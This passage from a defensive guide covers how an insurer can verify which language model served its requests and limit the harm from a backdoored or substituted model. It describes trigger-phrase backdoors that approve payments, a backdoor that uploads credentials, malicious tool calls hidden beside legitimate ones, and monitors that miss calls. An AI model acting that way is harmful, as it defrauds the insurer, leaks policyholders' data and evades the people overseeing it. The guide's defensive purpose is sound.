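Producing the proofs is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed several systems in November 2025. A general-purpose one took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. At that rate, proving a 300-token summary would take about nine days. A specialised system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model.

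Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs for a 2,000-token answer. The estimate seems too high, since a provider has to commit to its weights only once, and a single pass over a finished answer computes the scores for all its tokens. But even at 803 seconds per summary, the prover would need more than a year to process the 40,000 claims the insurer receives each year, and the insurer would probably want to use much larger models.

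### Checking a sample of the answers

Schemes that need less computation have the provider record something about every answer so that the customer can check a few. In TOPLOC, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. In LOGIC, it sends the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at selected positions. The customer runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers. Activation-DiFR works similarly with a smaller record. Such records typically take up 5 to 20 bytes per token, or at most about 6 KB for a 300-token summary.

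The provider has to hand over each record before it knows which answers the insurer will check, so it can't behave well only when audited, as it could if it recognised ordinary test requests.

TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it applies one threshold to all models, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Like an Activation-DiFR record, a record from either of the other two schemes shows only that the right model could have processed the text. A provider could write the summary with a cheap model, run it through the right one once to get the record, and still save money. Token-DiFR detects this substitution by comparing the chosen tokens, if the provider and customer share the random seed. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts could run any of these checks.

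### Signatures on each answer

Signing each answer would expose a router's changes and cost the provider almost nothing. The signature should cover the request as well as the answer, because a router could otherwise alter the question and return a genuine signed answer to the altered version. When an answer is streamed, a signature over the whole answer arrives only at the end, when an agent may already have acted on the first tool call.

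No major provider appears to sign its answers yet. The study of 428 routers found no major provider doing so in April 2026, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* still treats such signatures as something providers would have to adopt. OpenGradient's gateway signs a hash of each response, but the signature comes from the gateway, not the model provider, so it can't show that the answer was right when the gateway received it.

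A provider's signature would also help in a dispute, since the provider couldn't later deny having sent a particular summary. But it would not prove which model wrote the summary, because a provider that substitutes a cheaper model can sign that model's answers too.

### What each method proves

None of these methods can detect a backdoor in a model. If someone poisoned the training data of the model that summarises claims, the attested weights would be the poisoned ones, their hash would match the developer's, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the backdoored calculation ran correctly. The methods do, however, let the insurer keep relying on its other tests. If it has scanned an open-weight model on its own machines and the host attests the same hash, the scan's result applies to the weights the host is running.

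| | Which model ran | Whether the answer is unaltered | Privacy of the claim file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference, including the GPU | Proved if the program checks the weights against a known hash; for a closed model, only that the weights have not changed | Proved from the model to the customer | Protected from the host, unless it attacks the hardware or the published program leaks data |
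| Attested router | Not proved | Proved from the provider to the customer | Protected from the router's operator but not from the provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proved for the committed weights | Proved, because a changed answer fails the check | None from the provider |
| Record of activations | Only that the model could have processed the text | Not proved, because anyone with the weights can make a record for altered text | None |
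| Provider's signature | Only the provider's claim | Proved from the moment of signing | None |

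## Limiting the damage from a model that may be compromised

Suppose the insurer's staff read the contractor's letters and the scanner raised no alarm, but the letter-drafting model still recommends payment whenever a letter contains a phrase that nobody thought to test. The damage depends on what the model can do. A claims handler who reads each draft can reject the recommendation, but if the model can send the reply and release the money itself, the attack can succeed without anyone's approval.

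In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST (2025) advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that attacker-controlled output does less harm. Similarly, according to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, the OWASP project's leaders now open their list by telling developers to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and to make sure that nothing important breaks when someone fools it.

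### Controls that work without finding the backdoor

The most useful control is to give the model few permissions. The letter-drafting model needs to read one policy and one claim at a time, so its program should have access only to those. The program that carries out the model's requests has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model can ignore an instruction in the system prompt.

If the insurer does let a model make small payments, it can calculate the most it could lose:

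$$\text{largest loss} = \text{limit per payment} \times \text{payments per day} \times \text{days until someone checks}$$

If a model can make up to 20 payments a day of at most $500 each, and the payments are checked weekly, the largest possible loss between checks is $70,000. Checking daily reduces it to $10,000, whatever the backdoor's trigger is.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives an invented example of what happens without such limits. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies recommend checking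 permissions at every action, since a check at start-up can't catch misuse a month later. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Followed literally, that advice would stop the insurer from letting any agent handle claim files that contain medical reports.

Irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval. For the insurer, these include payments, deletions and letters, since a letter that promises payment may be binding. The approval screen has to show the action itself, not the model's description of it. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the replies never mentioned the hidden upload, and 95% to 97% of the malicious calls came alongside the call the user wanted. Someone who approved both calls with one click would have allowed the malicious one.

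People also stop reading the calls they are asked to approve. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the model has been right often enough. The insurer should therefore ask for approval rarely. An automatic monitor can check the rest, but it adds delay. Their monitor sent 43% of all calls to a second model for judgement, which added about half a second per call on average. It also let through two malicious calls that its first stage had flagged when the second model was very small.

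Blocking outbound connections stops a model's program from sending data to an attacker. The machine that drafts letters needs to reach the claims database and little else, so the insurer can block all other addresses. The exceptions need to be narrow, because the backdoor in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials to Amazon's cloud storage, and a rule that allowed all of Amazon's storage would have let the upload through. Data can also leave in the letters. A model that can read every claim could put one policyholder's details in a reply to another, which is another reason to let it read only one claim at a time.

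If the insurer's developers use a model to write code, they should review its code as they would a stranger's. They should scan it automatically for known kinds of flaw, check every new software package, run tests, and have a second developer read the changes before they go live. Even if a backdoor inserts a flaw only in certain years or projects, the flaw appears in the code, where a reviewer may find it without knowing the trigger. Reviewers miss some flaws, whether planted or accidental, so the finished program should also run with few permissions.

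None of these controls stops a model from leaving an awkward fact out of a summary, because doing so breaks no rule. The harm happens when a person believes the summary.

### Asking a second model

A second model can summarise the same claim file, and a program can compare the results. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Two summaries will usually differ in wording even when they agree, so the insurer should have both models fill in a form with the facts its test plan checks, such as the amount and date of the loss.

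The comparison works only if the models fail separately. Let $c$ be the chance that the second model has the same backdoor, and $e$ the chance that a clean second model makes the same mistake by accident. The chance that both models give the same wrong answer is

$$c + (1-c)\,e$$

If $e$ is 5% and the models share no backdoor, the comparison misses 5% of the bad summaries. If $c$ is 20%, with the same $e$, it misses 24%. A more accurate second model reduces $e$ but not $c$.

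Two models can be compromised together in several ways. If both were fine-tuned from the same base model, they may both inherit a backdoor from it, as Kurita and colleagues showed with BERT. Developers who build separate models may download the same poisoned web pages. The NSA estimates that buying enough expired domains to poison some well-known datasets would cost about $1,000, and in one case $60. Requests to two models from one provider pass through the same servers and filters. A router can alter both models' answers, or send both requests to one model under two names.

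Even two unrelated models read the same claim file. If a claimant has hidden an instruction in a letter, both may follow it.

The insurer's best choice is therefore to use another developer's model, with no known base model or teacher in common, and to access it without the router. By running an open-weight model on its own machines, the insurer would also avoid sharing the medical reports with another company.

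A second call makes sense when enough money depends on the answer. Let $L$ be the amount at stake, $k$ the price of the call, $d$ the share of files on which the models disagree, $r$ the cost of reviewing a disagreement, $p$ the chance that a summary hides something that leads to a wrong payment, and $q$ the chance that the comparison exposes it. The call pays for itself if

$$L > \frac{k + d\,r}{p\,q}$$

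Suppose the second call costs 10 cents, the models disagree on 5% of files, and each review takes half an hour of staff time, costing $20. If 10 of the 40,000 claims a year contain a trigger and the comparison exposes 80% of the bad summaries, the second call is worth making for claims above $5,500. If only one claim a year contains a trigger, the threshold rises to $55,000. The insurer doesn't know the true number, but ordinary mistakes also cost money, which lowers the threshold, so $5,500 seems a reasonable starting point. The insurer should also make a second call before refusing a claim of any size on suspicion of fraud, because the formula doesn't include the harm to an honest policyholder.

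When the models disagree, the insurer should hold the payment while a claims handler reads the original file. A third model's vote is a poor substitute, because two models with the same backdoor would outvote the sound one. If 6,000 claims a year are above the threshold, a 5% disagreement rate means about six reviews a week. Staff should record which model was wrong each time. If one model is repeatedly wrong about files that mention the same repair firm, the insurer should treat this as a suspected backdoor.

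### Pinned versions and a fixed set of test files

The insurer should pin both of its models. It should request the summarising model by a dated name, not an alias. For the letter-drafting model, it should record the hashes of the weights, adapter, chat template and settings, and have its software block anything that doesn't match from loading.

A dated model name doesn't prevent every change, as Anthropic's faults of 2025 showed, so the insurer also needs regression tests, which repeat the same inputs to see whether the results get worse. It can use the 300 closed claim files from its test plan. Suppose 15 of the 300 original summaries (5%) had a missing or altered fact. If errors occur independently, the standard deviation of that count is $\sqrt{300 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.8$, and the insurer can set its alert thresholds as follows.

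| Summaries with an error | Chance of this many or more if nothing has changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 or more | about 3% | Repeat the test on new files |
| 27 or more | about 0.2% | Switch to the fallback and contact the provider |

With a weekly test, the higher threshold would produce a false alarm about once in eight years. It would catch a rise in the error rate to 12% about 95% of the time. A rise to 8% would reach even the lower threshold in only about six weeks out of ten, but repeated tests would soon reveal it. Results on the same 300 files probably vary less than the calculation assumes, because the same difficult files tend to fail each time. The insurer should therefore run the test ten times at the start and adjust the thresholds to the variation it sees.

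These tests detect changes but not backdoors, because the 300 files almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The NSA suggests that a gradual decline in performance usually means the inputs have changed over time, and that an abrupt one more likely means an attack. This is a weak guide here because a backdoor doesn't affect ordinary results, and a legitimate update can change them suddenly.

The fallback is a second model that has already passed the same test. It has its own prompt, account and key, and its provider doesn't depend on the router. The insurer should use it for all its summaries one day each quarter, because a fallback that is never used may have an expired key or too low a usage limit. The insurer could go back to manual work only for the largest claims. Doing all 160 claims a working day by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take seven people who did nothing else.

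### Contract terms the insurer can check

A promise in a contract is more useful if the insurer can find out whether the provider keeps it.

| Subject | What to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Dated versions, and notice before the provider changes or retires one | Regression tests; the model name in each response |
| Subcontractors | The name of every company that handles claim files, and notice of new ones | Compare the list with any provider names in the router's responses |
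| Quantization | The numerical precision of each endpoint | Replay answers on a trusted copy if the weights are public; otherwise an audit |
| Training | No training on the insurer's data | An independent auditor's report; the answers won't reveal it |
| Logs | How long the provider keeps requests and who can read them | An auditor's report; a request for the insurer's own records |
| Audits | A yearly independent report, and answers to questions after an incident | Ask for the latest report before signing |
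| Incidents | Notice within a fixed number of hours, with a list of affected requests | Compare the list with the insurer's own log |

A short retention period protects policyholders' privacy but destroys evidence, so the insurer should keep its own log of requests and answers rather than rely on the provider's.

NSA recommends asking model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who never looked for poison could easily sign this, because they wouldn't know of any. NSA's better suggestion is that developers should ideally describe how they filter their data and show test results. The Atlantic Council more broadly advises buyers to "know your supplier", which means checking the security practices of every company in the chain. For the insurer, that includes the contractor who wrote the letters.

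The large providers' standard terms cover part of the list. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms both ruled out training on API customers' data by default, and Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. That policy doesn't promise notice of every change to a model. The insurer would probably have to negotiate for a promise about precision, and a small customer may not get one. The insurer's contract with the router binds only the router, so the insurer also needs to know which terms apply at the provider behind the router.

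### What official guidance and the law ask for

Most official guidance on poisoning is voluntary for an insurer. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance on data security. That guidance recommends recording where data came from, signing each version, keeping changes in a log that nobody can rewrite, and aborting the training run if the data store fails its certificate check. The insurer could adopt all of this for its 50,000 letters at little cost.

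One of its recommendations is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues five months later showed that extra clean data hardly helps.

The NIST taxonomy and OWASP's list, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, don't impose duties either. The taxonomy describes attacks and defences, and states that finding poisoned samples in a large training set may be very difficult. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, from CyberSaint, shows that "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permission or autonomy than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's list, above supply chains in fourth and poisoning in fifth. A ranking by experts doesn't measure how often attacks happen, but this one supports working on permissions first.

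Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

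Annex III includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Drafting letters about water damage is not on the list, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the insurer's current use of its two models. That would change if the claim summaries began to influence the price of someone's health insurance.

The Act places the Article 15 duties on the "provider", defined as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. An insurer that built a high-risk pricing system on a downloaded model could therefore be the provider, even though it didn't train the base model. If it bought the finished system, it would be a "deployer", with lighter duties. It would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

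Whatever the law requires of suppliers, only the insurer can decide what its models may do, which actions need approval and which summaries staff check against the claim file. A supplier also can't tell whether a recommendation to pay was right.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

Suppose a claims handler notices that three draft letters recommend payment despite obvious contradictions in the files, and that all three use the same odd phrase. This could be a coincidence, but the first steps in responding take so little effort that they are worth taking before anyone knows whether it is.

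1. **Isolate the model.** Stop it from sending letters or calling tools, and switch to the fallback. Keep the files, because they are evidence.
2. **Revoke its keys.** Cancel every key and password that the model's program could reach, and give the fallback new ones. If the model could run commands, assume that an attacker has copied them.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the requests, answers, tool calls, model versions and training records to storage that the program can't write to. For a model behind an API, ask the provider and the router to keep their records before the usual deletion date, and repeat the suspicious requests the same day, since the provider may soon change the model.
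4. **Replay past inputs.** Run the suspect letters through an isolated copy, with and without the phrase. If 54 of 60 claims that staff would refuse become payments with the phrase and only two do without it, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation. Then search all past letters for the phrase and reopen the claims it affected.
5. **Roll back.** Return to a version that doesn't show the behaviour, or retrain without the suspect data.
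6. **Notify.** Tell managers and lawyers at the start, then the contractor, the publisher of the base model or the provider, and any policyholders whose data or claims the backdoor affected.

If nobody has found a common phrase, the insurer can repeat its comparison with a model trained without the contractor's data, this time using a year's worth of letters.

The replay also helps to locate the source. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered after deployment back to the training examples that caused it. The insurer can start more simply, by searching the 50,000 letters for the phrase and looking up who wrote the replies. If the phrase appears in none of the letters, the insurer should try it on the original base model. If the base model has the backdoor, returning to an earlier adapter won't remove it, and the insurer needs a different base model.

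The insurer may have to report a breach before it finishes investigating. If the model leaked policyholders' details, EU data protection law gives the insurer 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A backdoor that only caused wrong payments may not count as a data breach, but the insurer's lawyers should decide that on the first day.

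The Australian Signals Directorate and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* both advise organisations to rehearse their response. The insurer could train a harmless backdoor into a test copy of the letter-drafting model, give the claims team a few letters that trigger it, and measure how long it takes for someone to report the drafts and for the fallback to be running.
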